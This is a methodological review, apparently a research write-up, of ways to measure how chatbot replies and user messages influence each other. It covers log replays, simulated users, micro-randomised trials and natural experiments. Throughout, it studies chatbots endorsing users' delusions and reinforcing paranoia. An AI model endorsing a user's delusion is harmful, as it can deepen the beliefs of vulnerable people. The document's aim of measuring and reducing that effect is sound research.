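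1. Fit a model with a hidden user state, differences between topics and an AI that responds to both, but no AI-to-human pathway.
2. Simulate many logs from it, with the same people, conversation lengths and rates of labelling error as the real one.
3. Fit the ordinary influence model to each simulated log.
4. Compare the resulting coefficients and test statistics with the real ones.

If the simulated logs often produce an AI-to-human coefficient as large as the one in the real log, the real log is not good evidence of influence. If they never do, the analyst has ruled out only the hidden causes included in the simulation. So Shalizi and Thomas suggest that people who believe in influence should build the best neutral models they can and show that even these fail to reproduce the result.

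The simulated users should come from a statistical model, not from a language model prompted to play a user. Lin and colleagues show that a language model fills in unstated details about its character from the conversation. In their illustration, the same 30-year-old man may become a serious athlete when an AI coach uses technical terms and a less active person when it doesn't. Changing the AI would then change who the user is, which is the bias the simulation should help detect.

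Mehta and colleagues plan to release yes/no labels but no text or timestamps. Their analysis already depends on where each conversation begins and ends, so other researchers should be able to add conversation intercepts and simulate no-influence models. Only the original team can add text controls or match conversations by topic.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the whole estimate. Suppose the user is sometimes in a bad state that multiplies the probability of a delusional message by $R$. Among turns with the same recorded history, he is in this state for a share $p_1$ of those that follow an endorsing reply and a share $p_0$ of those that follow other replies. If the replies have no effect, endorsement will still appear to multiply the probability by

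$$\frac{1 + (R-1)\,p_1}{1 + (R-1)\,p_0} .$$

In the model of Mehta and colleagues, one flagged reply multiplies the odds that the user's next message is delusional by about 1.7. For a user whose messages are rarely delusional, this is close to the effect on the probability. If the bad state is present after 20% of harmless replies, it could explain the entire effect under these conditions:

| The bad state multiplies the probability by | Share of endorsing replies after which it must be present |
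|---|---|
| 2 | Over 100%, so impossible |
| 3 | 69% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 8 | 44% |

A bad night that only doubled the risk could not account for the estimate. It could account for the lower end of the 95% interval for the average slope, a multiplier of about 1.45, but only if the state were present after 74% of endorsing replies. A topic could easily account for the estimate. In the delusion and cooking example, the topic multiplies the probability by 15 and is present after 91% of endorsing replies and 25% of the others, which creates a false multiplier of 3. Conversation intercepts are therefore the first thing to add to the existing analysis.

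The calculation can't show whether such a state exists. Shalizi and Thomas make the same point about linear models, where suitably chosen hidden effects can reproduce any regression coefficient. The analyst has to judge what is plausible, for example by measuring how much the rate of delusional messages differs between topics, or between nights when the user slept and nights when he didn't.

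## Replaying and editing logs to test the AI's side

Hidden causes are a much smaller problem when measuring what influences the AI, because an analyst can rerun the AI with one earlier message changed. This intervention measures the user's influence on the AI and the AI's influence on itself. It can't measure the AI's influence on the user or the user's influence on themselves, because the analyst can't rerun the user.

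In the regression model Mehta and colleagues fitted, AI self-influence made the largest contribution. A replay could also confirm or refute that estimate without any assumption about the users.

### The procedure

1. Fix the model version, the sampling settings and everything the model received, including the system prompt, stored memories and all earlier messages.
2. Choose points in the logs by a rule, for example a random sample of the exchanges that followed a flagged AI reply.
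3. At each point, generate many replies from the unchanged history. These are the baseline, and they should resemble the logged replies.
4. Edit one earlier message and generate the same number of replies.
5. Mix the two sets and label them without showing the labeller which history each reply came from.
6. Compare the change with the one that the fitted model predicts for the same points.

For the last step, suppose that 50% of the baseline replies at some point in a conversation endorse the delusion. Mehta and colleagues estimate that the AI's last flagged reply added 0.95 to the log-odds, so rewriting it as a harmless reply should lower the share to 28%. Rewriting the user's flagged message instead should lower it to 22%, because their latest estimate for its effect is 1.25. If the real changes were much smaller, the regression coefficients probably reflected a shared topic rather than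 influence. The real changes could also be somewhat larger than predicted, because labelling errors weaken the coefficients, whereas the analyst knows exactly what the edit changed.

The analyst needs many replies because model output is partly random. With 20 replies per version, the difference at a single point in the logs has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. Averaging the difference over 200 such points reduces the standard error to about 1 percentage point.

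Blind labelling matters because the history affects how a judge scores the same text. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) generated replies from a well-written and a degraded version of the same role-play conversations, then swapped the history that the judge saw. Identical replies scored 0.16 points lower on average next to the well-written history, which is about a third of the 0.49-point difference between the replies generated from the two versions. A labeller can safely see the user's last message if it is the same in both versions.

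### Editing a user's message

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) estimated human-to-AI influence from logs and then tested it by replay. In one of its studies, 111 people played the end of a game of Othello with help from GPT-5.5, which had the best next move in its input. In the logs, the odds that the assistant would name the best move were 13 times as high when the person directly asked for a move. But the request may not explain all of that difference, because people may ask directly more often at certain stages of the game or when they are already losing.

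The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite real messages. For example, "Would a7 be a good move now?" became "What would be a good move now?", while the board and the earlier conversation stayed the same. The share of replies that named the best move rose from 46% to 94%. The opposite rewrite lowered it from 94% to 74%. The odds changed by factors of about 18 and 5.5, one above and one below the factor of 13 estimated from the logs. The results match only roughly because the regression compares requests with all other messages, while the rewrites compare them with questions about a particular move.

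Another rewrite turned questions about the next move into questions about the last one. The share of replies that described the board rose from 16% to 94%. This raised the odds by a factor of about 80, compared with 3 in the logs. The test used only 32 messages, but the gap is too large to be chance alone. Rewrites such as "How did b7 turn out?" may call for a description of the board more strongly than the questions players usually wrote, such as "was that correct?". A replay measures the effect of the edit, and an edit can be more extreme than the natural differences between messages.

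### Editing the AI's own replies

When Chen edited the disturbing messages out of the history, the chatbot's stance returned. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of AI self-influence from a real conversation. A user asked for code that used one method of mapping data and three turns later asked for a different method. The model copied a setting from its earlier code that didn't belong in the new code, which introduced a bug. When the earlier code was left out of the history, the model answered correctly.

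The team also replayed many real conversations with every earlier AI reply replaced by a placeholder. The new replies were about as relevant but modestly worse. The earlier replies in these logs came from other models. When the researchers gave each model its own earlier replies instead, removing them often made little difference to quality. These results are weak evidence about influence because two equally good replies can differ in whether they endorse a delusion.

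Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a larger test on 2,973 conversations in which a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece. They kept the user's messages and replaced every AI reply before the last with "Acknowledged". The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software functions and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, presumably because the model needed its earlier code. Like the average, a single coefficient for AI self-influence would hide these differences.

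A shorter history alone could have caused the improvement. To test this, the researchers repeated the placeholder in 264 of the conversations until it had as many words as the original reply. The score rose by 0.068 with the long placeholder and 0.069 with the short one. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) used a similar control when measuring the effect that pressure toward a wrong answer still had on models after a reset. That effect was 0.303, compared with −0.007 after a neutral history with the same number of turns.

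Li, Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement raised the score. They interpret this as widespread sensitivity to single replies. However, they compare each edited run with the original score, not with an unedited rerun, so chance could explain part of the result. Even with the sampling temperature at zero, which is supposed to remove most randomness, only 43 of 60 selected edits gave the same kind of result three times in a row.

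The researchers tried about six edits per conversation. If an unedited rerun of a failed conversation succeeded 10% of the time, six reruns would include at least one success in 47% of conversations. With edits, the researchers found at least one success in 48.4% of failed conversations on tasks with a yes/no score, so rerunning alone could explain most of that figure. The average over all 2,973 conversations doesn't have this problem, because the researchers didn't select those conversations for having gone badly.

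### When a replay departs from the original

Editing a chatbot's message in a log can make the conversation incoherent. Suppose the chatbot suggested checking a bus timetable and the man with the shop receipts later wrote "The timetable proves it". If an analyst replaces the suggestion with "Acknowledged", his message refers to something that nobody mentioned, and the model's next reply may express confusion. In one real conversation that Huang and colleagues quote, the user asked for references and then wrote "The second one is not working", which makes no sense if the references are removed.

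Edits that break the conversation's coherence can also weaken the effect under study. Simhi and colleagues found that a model's answer to a repeated question depended on the preceding conversation more often when that conversation had stayed on one topic. An analyst should therefore edit as little as possible. For example, the chatbot's edited reply could still mention the timetable but call the repeated numbers a coincidence. The analyst can then use a language model to score how predictable the user's later messages are after each edit, and discard edits that make them much less predictable. Editing the user's latest message avoids the problem because no later message depends on it.

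Donated logs often lack the system prompt and stored memories. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers given with the full history, a summary or no history, but cautions that its setup was not a replay in a consumer chat product. If 29% of the logged replies endorse a delusion but only 15% of replies do in reruns of the unedited logs, the analyst is testing a different system from the one that produced the logs. Trying several plausible system prompts at least shows whether the estimated influence depends on the prompt.

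**Retired models.** Developers have kept many old models available, but not all. A substitute model can probably show the direction of an effect but not its size. When Li, Bianchi and colleagues repeated their tests on four models, turning a question about a particular move into a direct request always raised the share of replies that named the best move, but the increase ranged from 18 to 55 percentage points.

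### Adding a small experiment

Replay supplies what a model would have written, but not how a person would have responded. Jin and Syrgkanis obtain the missing part from a small randomised experiment. Let $X$ be the context, $M$ the reply and $Y$ the outcome. The experiment assigns models at random and gives the average outcome after each reply,

$$r(x,m) = E[Y \mid X=x,\, M=m].$$

The replay gives the distribution of replies $p(m \mid x,a)$ that model $a$ would write in context $x$. Their theorem states that the model's value in that context is the average of one over the other:

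$$q(x,a) = E_{M \sim p(\cdot \mid x,a)}\,[\,r(x,M)\,].$$

Suppose the experiment shows that, in some context, users follow an endorsing reply with a delusional message 30% of the time, and any other reply 20% of the time. If replays show that model A endorses the delusion 40% of the time and model B 10%, the expected rates of delusional user messages are 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 20% = 24% for A and 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 20% = 21% for B.

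The theorem assumes that a model affects the outcome only through its reply. It also needs five numbered assumptions:

- The experiment chooses the model at random.
- The replay produces the same distribution of replies as live use, and the experiment covers all of those replies.
- The outcome depends on the context, the reply and the user's hidden state in the same way in the logs, in the experiment and in later use.
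- Given the context and the model, the reply is unrelated to the user's hidden state.
- The contexts in the experiment represent the ones the analyst cares about.

The fourth assumption generally fails over several rounds, so the theorem applies only to a single round of generation. The theorem could support an estimate of how one reply affects the next message, but not a comparison of a month with model B to a month with model A.

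The formula doesn't use ordinary usage logs, and a larger log would not remove the bias that comes from users choosing their own models. The experiment and the replay determine the answer, and logs can only reduce the random error in estimating it. In a test with news summaries scored by an AI judge, Jin and Syrgkanis measured the quality lost by recommending the wrong model. With 20 randomised scores and 2,000 log records, the loss was 0.0170 using the experiment alone and 0.0128 using the best method that used the logs. With 200 randomised scores, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128.

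The theorem covers only models that were in the experiment, and for those the experiment's own averages are already unbiased. Replay makes the estimates more precise because it can supply many replies for each context. The same reasoning should extend to a new model if all its replies resemble ones that people received in the experiment, which would be more useful to a developer.

### Comparing the reply the user saw with one he didn't

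Replay can help measure AI-to-human influence even without an experiment. The analyst takes the input that produced a logged reply, draws another reply from the same model, and tests whether this new reply predicts the user's next message as well as the logged one does. Both replies reflect whatever the AI could detect about the user, but only the logged reply could have influenced him, because he never saw the other.

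In the earlier example of a frightened user who ignores the AI, nine-tenths of his fear carries over to the next exchange and every noise term has a variance of 1. The analyst now predicts his next score from three things: his last score, the reply he saw and the reply he didn't. Each has a variance of 2, a covariance of 1 with each of the others, and a covariance of 0.9 with his next score. All three therefore get the same coefficient $b$, where

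$$2b + b + b = 0.9, \qquad b = 0.225 .$$

The difference between the coefficients for the two replies is zero, which is correct. The ordinary regression gave the reply he saw a false coefficient of 0.30. If each extra point in that reply really raised his next score by 0.2, the coefficients would be about 0.41 and 0.21, which differ by the true 0.2.

This works because the two replies are interchangeable except that the user read one of them. The analyst doesn't have to measure the user's fear or model how it changes.

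With yes/no labels, the analyst can keep only the exchanges where one reply endorses the delusion and the other doesn't. Suppose a user is frightened in half of all exchanges. In those, the AI endorses his delusion 80% of the time, and his next message is delusional 60% of the time. In the other half, these rates are 20% and 10%. The replies never affect him in either half. Across the whole log, his next message is delusional after 50% of endorsing replies and 20% of other replies. Among exchanges with one reply of each kind, it is delusional 35% of the time, whichever reply he saw.

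The comparison has its own requirements:

- The extra reply must come from the same model version, input and settings as the original. If so, seen and unseen replies will endorse the delusion equally often on average, which is easy to check.
- If the user regenerated a reply, the analyst should again use the first one.
- The labeller must not see the user's next message, which could reveal which reply he had read.
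- The AI's replies to the same input must vary, as positivity requires.

It also needs a lot of data. In the example with a true effect of 0.2, an analyst would need about 540 exchanges to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Drawing many unseen replies at each point and controlling for their average reduces the number to about 230.

The closest published method comes from Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*. They propose that online services record at least one item that each user could have received but didn't, along with how likely it was relative to the item shown. They show that these records are enough to identify the effect of a feature even when hidden traits affect both what people receive and how they respond. If a chatbot service doesn't provide these relative probabilities, the analyst can sample several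 extra replies instead. The estimated effect of endorsement would still include the effect of any extra warmth in endorsing replies. No published study appears to have used this design to estimate how a chatbot's reply affects the user's next message.

### Simulated users

If a second language model plays the user, researchers can rerun both sides. Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations, each beginning with the user worrying that coworkers had deliberately left them out of lunch. GPT-4o-mini played users with different levels of paranoia and chatbots with six personas, including one that reinforced paranoia and one that asked questions. Another copy of the model scored each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. The user's score predicted the chatbot's next score with a coefficient of 0.450, and the chatbot's score predicted the user's next score with a coefficient of 0.374.

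The 0.450 is evidence about a real chatbot, though one with an assigned persona. The 0.374 describes how GPT-4o-mini responds when it plays a suspicious employee. It estimates AI-to-human influence only if people respond as the model does, and Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations reveal little about human thinking.

Simulated users can respond differently from real ones. When Othello players thought aloud, the odds that the assistant would simply give them the best move fell by more than half (an odds ratio of 0.44). When Li, Bianchi and colleagues replaced the players with language models, thinking aloud more than doubled those odds (2.22). The simulated messages closely matched the style of the real ones, with a similarity of 0.97 out of 1, so matching users' style does not ensure that a simulation will respond as they do.

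Results can also depend on which model plays the user. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) simulated 23,400 conversations to study when users treat a chatbot as having a mind. Giving the chatbot memories of the user increased this tendency in some user models but not in others. A study with only one user model can't detect this difference.

In longer simulations, a simulated user's character can drift in response to the chatbot's replies. Lin and colleagues reduce this drift by asking the simulated user about unstated traits, then adding the answers to the persona in every condition. This helped when the traits were relevant to the outcome, but less relevant traits sometimes made the bias worse. Even when the character doesn't drift, the conversations soon differ. In an example from *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two conversations with the same persona but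 different chatbot conditions had diverged by turn 13. Comparing them measures the accumulated effect of all the earlier differences, not the effect of the latest reply.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, work out when simulated responses can stand in for human ones. The two need not match, as long as researchers can learn from human data how to convert one into the other. This requires two conditions:

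- **Surrogacy:** once we know the simulated response and the person's characteristics, knowing which treatment the person received tells us nothing more about the human response.
- **Comparability:** the relationship between simulated and human responses is the same in the new study as in the data used to learn it.

For the man with the shop receipts, surrogacy would mean that the simulated user's answer captures everything about how an endorsing reply affects him. This is less plausible for a single simulated answer, which contains a lot of random noise, so Persson and colleagues recommend averaging several. In archived experiments from the media site Upworthy, the raw simulated responses recovered only 39% of the effect on people, and a flexible conversion learned from human data closed the gap.

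Researchers can check these conditions against past experiments, but to check them for a new treatment, they must also observe how people respond to it. For severe delusions, that would require the kind of experiment that Mehta and colleagues consider unethical.

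## Testing the human side with experiments

Researchers can't rerun a person, but they can randomise what a chatbot sends in new conversations. The people or moments that get different replies are then alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, so a hidden cause such as fear or lack of sleep no longer biases the comparison. For measuring how one kind of reply affects the user, the available designs rank as follows, from strongest to weakest:

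| Design | What varies | What researchers can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-level randomisation | Individual replies, at random | The effect of one kind of reply on the user's next messages | Covers only replies that are safe to send |
| Randomised chatbot conditions | Each person's chatbot, at random | The effect of one chatbot instead of another, including lasting effects | Can't show which replies mattered |
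| Natural experiments | Everybody's chatbot, at a known date | A change in users' messages after that date | Something else may have changed at the same time |
| Ordinary logs | Replies, in response to the user | A gain in prediction | Hidden causes |

For a developer who wants to know whether to replace one chatbot with another, randomised conditions are the best design.

### Randomising single replies

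Turn-level randomisation comes from mobile health, where researchers call it a micro-randomised trial. A phone app might decide at random, hundreds of times per participant, whether to suggest a walk, and researchers then compare how many steps people take in the next half hour. With a chatbot, each decision could work like this:

1. The user sends a message, and the system checks that the moment is suitable for the experiment.
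2. The model drafts two replies to the same history. One agrees with the user's hunch and the other takes no position, but they have similar length and warmth.
3. The system sends one of them at random and records both drafts and their probabilities.
4. A labeller who hasn't seen the reply scores the user's next message.

Fresh and Shin list message-level intervention as one way to estimate message effects. Matching the two drafts also reduces bundling, although the agreeing draft may still differ from the neutral one in ways nobody thought to match.

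The usual estimand is the causal excursion effect. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, define it for yes/no outcomes. With two kinds of reply and an outcome in the next message, their definition becomes

$$\log\frac{E[\,Y_t(\bar A_{t-1},\,1)\mid I_t=1\,]}{E[\,Y_t(\bar A_{t-1},\,0)\mid I_t=1\,]} .$$

$Y_t$ is 1 if the user's next message endorses the hunch. The final number in each bracket is 1 if the current reply agrees and 0 if it takes no position. $\bar A_{t-1}$ stands for all the earlier replies, which stay as the trial assigned them. $I_t = 1$ means the moment was suitable. The name refers to a brief departure, or excursion, from the trial's own rule for choosing replies.

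The effect therefore depends on that rule. Suppose an agreeing reply raises the chance that the user endorses the hunch from 20% to 30% if the previous reply was neutral, but only from 40% to 44% if the previous reply also agreed. In a trial where the chatbot agrees half the time, the average chance is 30% after a neutral reply and 37% after an agreeing one, a ratio of 1.23. If it agrees 10% of the time, the averages are 22% and 31.4%, a ratio of 1.43. The ratios differ even though the people and replies are the same in both trials, so a study needs to report its randomisation probabilities. Neither ratio measures the effect of a chatbot that always agrees compared with one that never does.

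Sequential ignorability and positivity hold at every suitable moment because the researchers set the probabilities. Lin and Qian also prove that their estimator converges to the right answer even if the analyst's model of how the history affects the outcome is wrong. This is a large advantage over the time-series models, which depend on summarising the history well.

Randomisation doesn't solve the problem of users who leave. Someone who closes the chat after a sceptical reply sends no next message, so comparing only the messages that arrive would bring back selection bias. It is safer to use an outcome that exists for every user, such as whether they endorse the hunch within 24 hours of the reply.

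*Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) extends the idea to outcomes at the end of a trial, such as whether a user still holds a belief a month later. The trial continues as usual after the excursion, so this long-term effect includes any later changes the reply causes. Suppose each of two sceptical replies would lower a user's final conviction by 2 points. The system sends a sceptical reply at half of all suitable moments, and an early one makes an extra 20% of users quit before the second opportunity. The early reply then lowers final conviction by an average of 2 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.8 points, because some of those who quit would have received another. In a trial of activity suggestions, Qian found that early suggestions improved long-term habits more than later ones, which is a good reason to report chatbot effects separately for early and late turns.

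*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method can detect an effect with few participants. For five weeks, 25 psychotherapy students practised by talking to AI-simulated patients. After each session, the system chose one of four review activities with equal probability. The activities differed in whether students got AI feedback and in whether they reflected on single utterances or the whole session. On a 7-point scale, students rated AI feedback with utterance-level reflection 1.29 points more useful than session-level reflection without feedback (95% interval 0.29 to 2.29).

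The trial detected an effect even though the median student had only seven random assignments. But students rated only 91 of their 171 practice sessions, and the activity may have affected whether they gave a rating. A software bug also compromised the comparison condition, affecting 48% of decision points. Students asked fewer strong questions in the session after the activity they rated most useful. Louie and colleagues randomised what happened after a conversation, whereas a study of AI-to-human influence would have to randomise the messages within it.

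### Randomising the whole chatbot

A simpler experiment assigns each person a chatbot and measures their opinions before and after. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) did this for both sides of the conversation. Each of the 266 participants got one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. A control group read an AI-written argument against their own opinion and could search the web. A second group debated GPT-4o, which was instructed to oppose them, for at least ten minutes. A third group had the same debate with a personalised version, which was given details such as their age, occupation and general opinions.

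The table shows the average change in stance on a five-point scale, ignoring its direction:

| Group | Change in people's stance | Change in the model's stance |
|---|---|---|
| Static text | 0.75 | None (no conversation) |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

After adjusting for topic, Jiang and colleagues estimate that conversation added 0.12 points to people's change with the standard chatbot and 0.18 with the personalised one, neither of which is statistically significant. The corresponding figures for the model are 1.20 and 1.46, both highly significant. The researchers conclude that people barely changed while the model changed a lot.

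The result for people is less clear than this suggests. The control group also read an argument written by an AI, so the experiment measures what conversation adds to reading, not whether AI arguments change minds. The 95% interval for the standard chatbot runs from about −0.22 to 0.46, and its upper end is more than half the change in the control group. The measure also ignores direction, so it counts a participant who moved away from the chatbot's position the same as one who moved toward it.

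The model's shift is harder to attribute to the participants. Its starting stance was an instruction from the researchers, and GPT-4o may have drifted back toward its usual position as the conversation grew longer, whatever the participant wrote. Rerunning the debates with neutral user messages would show how much of the shift happens anyway. Jiang and colleagues also write that personalisation amplified the shifts on both sides, but the two chatbot groups differ by only 0.06 points for people and 0.29 for the model. By the reported standard deviations, these are 0.3 and 1.7 standard errors, so neither is significant. (They give the number of people analysed as 259, but the group sizes add up to 249.)

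Even in a randomised experiment, comparisons between individual replies are usually observational. When the chatbot asked about real organisations or sources, the participant's next message showed a change of stance 83% of the time, more often than after any other strategy. But GPT-4o chose the strategies in response to the conversation, not at random, and this analysis includes only the 73 participants who ended up changing their opinion.

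An experiment in *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared six models in conversations about policy, which averaged ten minutes and 6.6 participant messages. On 12 topics, it found no significant overall difference between the models in their effect on people's beliefs. Replacing one model with another may therefore change little in a short policy conversation, even if both models influence people, but the result could be different over months of daily use.

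### Natural experiments at model updates

When a company updates its chatbot's model, the change reaches users on a date they didn't choose. Qiu and colleagues used such dates in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* to analyse WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations from 167,062 people who used a ChatGPT mirror site over about a year. They extracted concepts related to morality, politics or religion from the users' messages and measured how diverse these were. They expected diversity to fall faster after each update, because a new model has learned from more recent human text and may repeat people's own ideas back to them.

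The method, a regression kink design, tests whether the slope of a trend changes abruptly at a known date. For example, diversity might fall by 0.001 a week before an update and by 0.003 a week afterwards. Most other causes, such as a slowly changing mix of users, would change the slope gradually, so an abrupt change on the day of the update is evidence that the update caused it.

On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three updates that the researchers could test. For the last update of GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, several alternative measures showed no significant change, and one changed in the opposite direction. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users to check that the downturns were not just due to a change in who used the site. For these users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two fell significantly, and the main measure was not one of them (p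 = 0.07). Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Qiu and colleagues warn that other causes that change over time can bias the estimates from a kink design. They describe their results as early-stage evidence, say they aren't certain why diversity dropped, and call for randomised trials. Researchers outside AI companies could run such a trial with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

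People may also write differently to a new model without thinking differently. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, examined about 140,000 sessions from 7,955 users. They found that people quickly settle into ways of writing to a chatbot, but that some patterns change with version updates. A change in the trend of users' text diversity could therefore reflect new prompting habits. Even a real fall in the diversity of ideas across a population would not show that any individual had become more convinced of a belief, or which replies were responsible.

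Two additions would make such studies more convincing. Analysts can look for kinks at many dates without an update, since three kinks at update dates are weak evidence if kinks are common. A company can also turn the natural experiment into a randomised one by releasing an update to a random half of its users first and using the other half to estimate what would have happened without it.

### A protocol for validating time-series models

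Experiments on harmless topics can also test the time-series methods themselves. If a model fitted to ordinary logs correctly predicts the results of experiments, its estimates deserve more trust in cases where nobody can run one. A validation study could follow these steps:

1. Randomly divide new conversations into a control arm, where the chatbot replies as usual, and an experimental arm, where the system randomises replies at chosen turns.
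2. Fit the time-series model to the control-arm logs only. The people, chatbot, topics and labels are then the same in both arms.
3. Use the fitted model to simulate the experiment, with the same randomisation probabilities and the same outcome. Publish the predicted effect and its uncertainty before anyone sees the experimental results.
4. Run the experimental arm, and label messages without showing the labeller which reply the user received.
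5. Compare the predicted and measured effects.

The third step is easy to get wrong because effects from models and trials are on different scales. A rise from 15% to 23% is an increase of 0.53 in log-odds, but about 0.43 as a log ratio of probabilities, the scale used for the excursion effect. An analyst who compared the two numbers directly would wrongly conclude that they disagree, when both describe the same change.

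The comparison itself has four parts:

- **Sign.** A model that predicts harm where the experiment finds benefit is useless for choosing replies, however well it fits the logs.
- **Size.** The difference between prediction and result should be small compared with the uncertainty of both.
- **Decay.** The predicted effects on the user's second and third messages should match too. An experiment measures total effects, so the prediction must be of total effects too.
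- **Interval coverage.** About 95% of the model's 95% intervals should contain the true effect. Since the experimental estimates are also uncertain, the analyst should check intervals for the difference between prediction and result. This requires many comparisons, for example one for each of 20 unrelated topics. Four or more misses out of 20 would be strong evidence that the intervals are too narrow, because correct intervals would miss that often less than 2% of the time.

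Testing several models against the experiment takes little extra work. For example, researchers could include one with conversation intercepts, one without them, and one with a hidden user state. If only the model without intercepts predicts too large an effect, the topic of conversation was probably confounding that model's estimate.

### The record of such comparisons in other fields

Economists have made comparisons like this since 1986, when Robert LaLonde studied a job-training programme that had randomly assigned applicants. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews that study and later research. In the experiment, training raised men's yearly earnings by about $886. LaLonde then replaced the randomised control group with men from national surveys and tried to recover the same figure by regression. The estimates varied widely and were often large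 and negative. Tests of how well each regression fitted the data did little to identify which estimates were close to the experimental result.

A major cause was poor overlap. The men in the programme had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while those in the two surveys had earned $14,000 and $19,000. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to the experimental result for a subset of LaLonde's sample by using only the survey members who resembled the trainees. But when Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data, placebo tests generally did not support the assumption that no hidden causes affected the remaining comparison. They concluded that nonexperimental methods can sometimes reproduce experimental results.

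Results from advertising are less encouraging. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analysed 663 large advertising experiments on Facebook. For each one, they also estimated the ad's effect without using the control group, by comparing users who had seen the ad with users who hadn't and adjusting for over 5,000 features of each user. The table gives the median estimate of how much an ad increased each type of outcome.

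| Outcome | Experiment | Machine-learning adjustment | Matching on the probability of seeing the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook chooses ads through auctions that use detailed information about the user at that moment, which it doesn't normally keep for later analysis. A chatbot log with only yes/no labels also lacks this kind of detail.

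Social influence is the closest parallel to conversation, and there the results were much better. *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) used an experiment in which Facebook randomly hid some posts where a friend had shared a link. Seeing the post made users 6.8 times as likely to share the link themselves. A naive comparison of people who had and hadn't seen such posts put the figure at 28.5, and adjusting for age and gender helped little. Adding how often each person had shared links from the same website in the previous six months lowered the estimate to 8.9. Adjusting for more than 3,700 measures, mostly of past sharing, gave 7.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from the experimental result.

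This is encouraging for time-series models, which all adjust for the speaker's own past behavior. But Eckles and Bakshy had six months of closely related behavior for each person, whereas a simple VAR uses a few recent labels. They also caution that the method may not work for new or rare behaviors, because nobody has a history of them. It may therefore not work for a person's first delusion, which is both new and rare.

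Eckles and Bakshy also describe a design that resembles the validation protocol. Researchers randomly assign participants either to receive a random treatment or to choose their own. The best-known studies of this kind had only 445 and 202 participants, and in those samples the unadjusted estimates were already statistically indistinguishable from the experimental ones. With no demonstrable bias to remove, the studies could not show that adjustment removes it. A validation study of chatbots needs enough data and enough confounding to detect a bad method's errors.

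No published study appears to have compared an estimate of AI-to-human influence from chatbot logs with an experimental result. For human-to-AI influence, the closest thing to such a comparison is Li, Bianchi and colleagues' replays of Othello conversations. Until someone makes the comparison for AI-to-human influence, these precedents give only a rough idea of what to expect. A study that stores the chatbot's whole input should estimate influence more accurately than the advertising studies did, because it has the information the chatbot based its replies on. A study with only short yes/no histories could easily be as inaccurate as they were.

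### How many turns an experiment needs

In the model of Mehta and colleagues, an endorsing reply adds 0.53 to the log-odds that the user's next message is delusional. With harmless beliefs, suppose researchers want to detect an effect of the same size and that users endorse the belief in 15% of their messages after a neutral reply. The odds would rise from 0.176 to 0.300 and the probability from 15% to about 23%. The number of turns needed for each kind of reply is

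$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = 7.84 \times \frac{0.1275+0.1776}{0.081^2} \approx 365 .$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The formula treats all turns as independent and all users as alike, so the number needed in practice will usually be higher.

**Clustering.** Turns by the same person resemble each other. If researchers randomly assign each person to one chatbot, and each person contributes 20 turns with a correlation of 0.1 between them, they need 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many turns as they would if the turns were independent, or about 1,060 turns from 53 people for each chatbot. If they randomise single replies instead, each person receives both kinds, and stable differences between people largely cancel out. People also differ in how strongly they respond,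 but if these differences are as large as Mehta and colleagues estimate, they raise the number of turns needed by only about 5%. Roughly 40 people in total, with 20 randomised turns each, would be enough.

Users may differ in how often they endorse the belief to begin with. If half endorse it in 5% of their messages and half in 25%, the average is still 15%, but adding 0.53 to everyone's log-odds raises that average to 22.2% instead of 23.1%. The experiment therefore needs more turns, about 455 for each kind of reply.

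The effects of earlier replies carry over to the user's current message. Because the system chose those replies at random, they don't bias the estimate of the immediate effect. Delayed effects are harder to measure, however. In Mehta and colleagues' model, a reply adds about 0.22 to the log-odds of the user's second message directly and another 0.06 through the user's first message. Detecting this total effect of 0.28 would take about 1,400 turns for each kind of reply.

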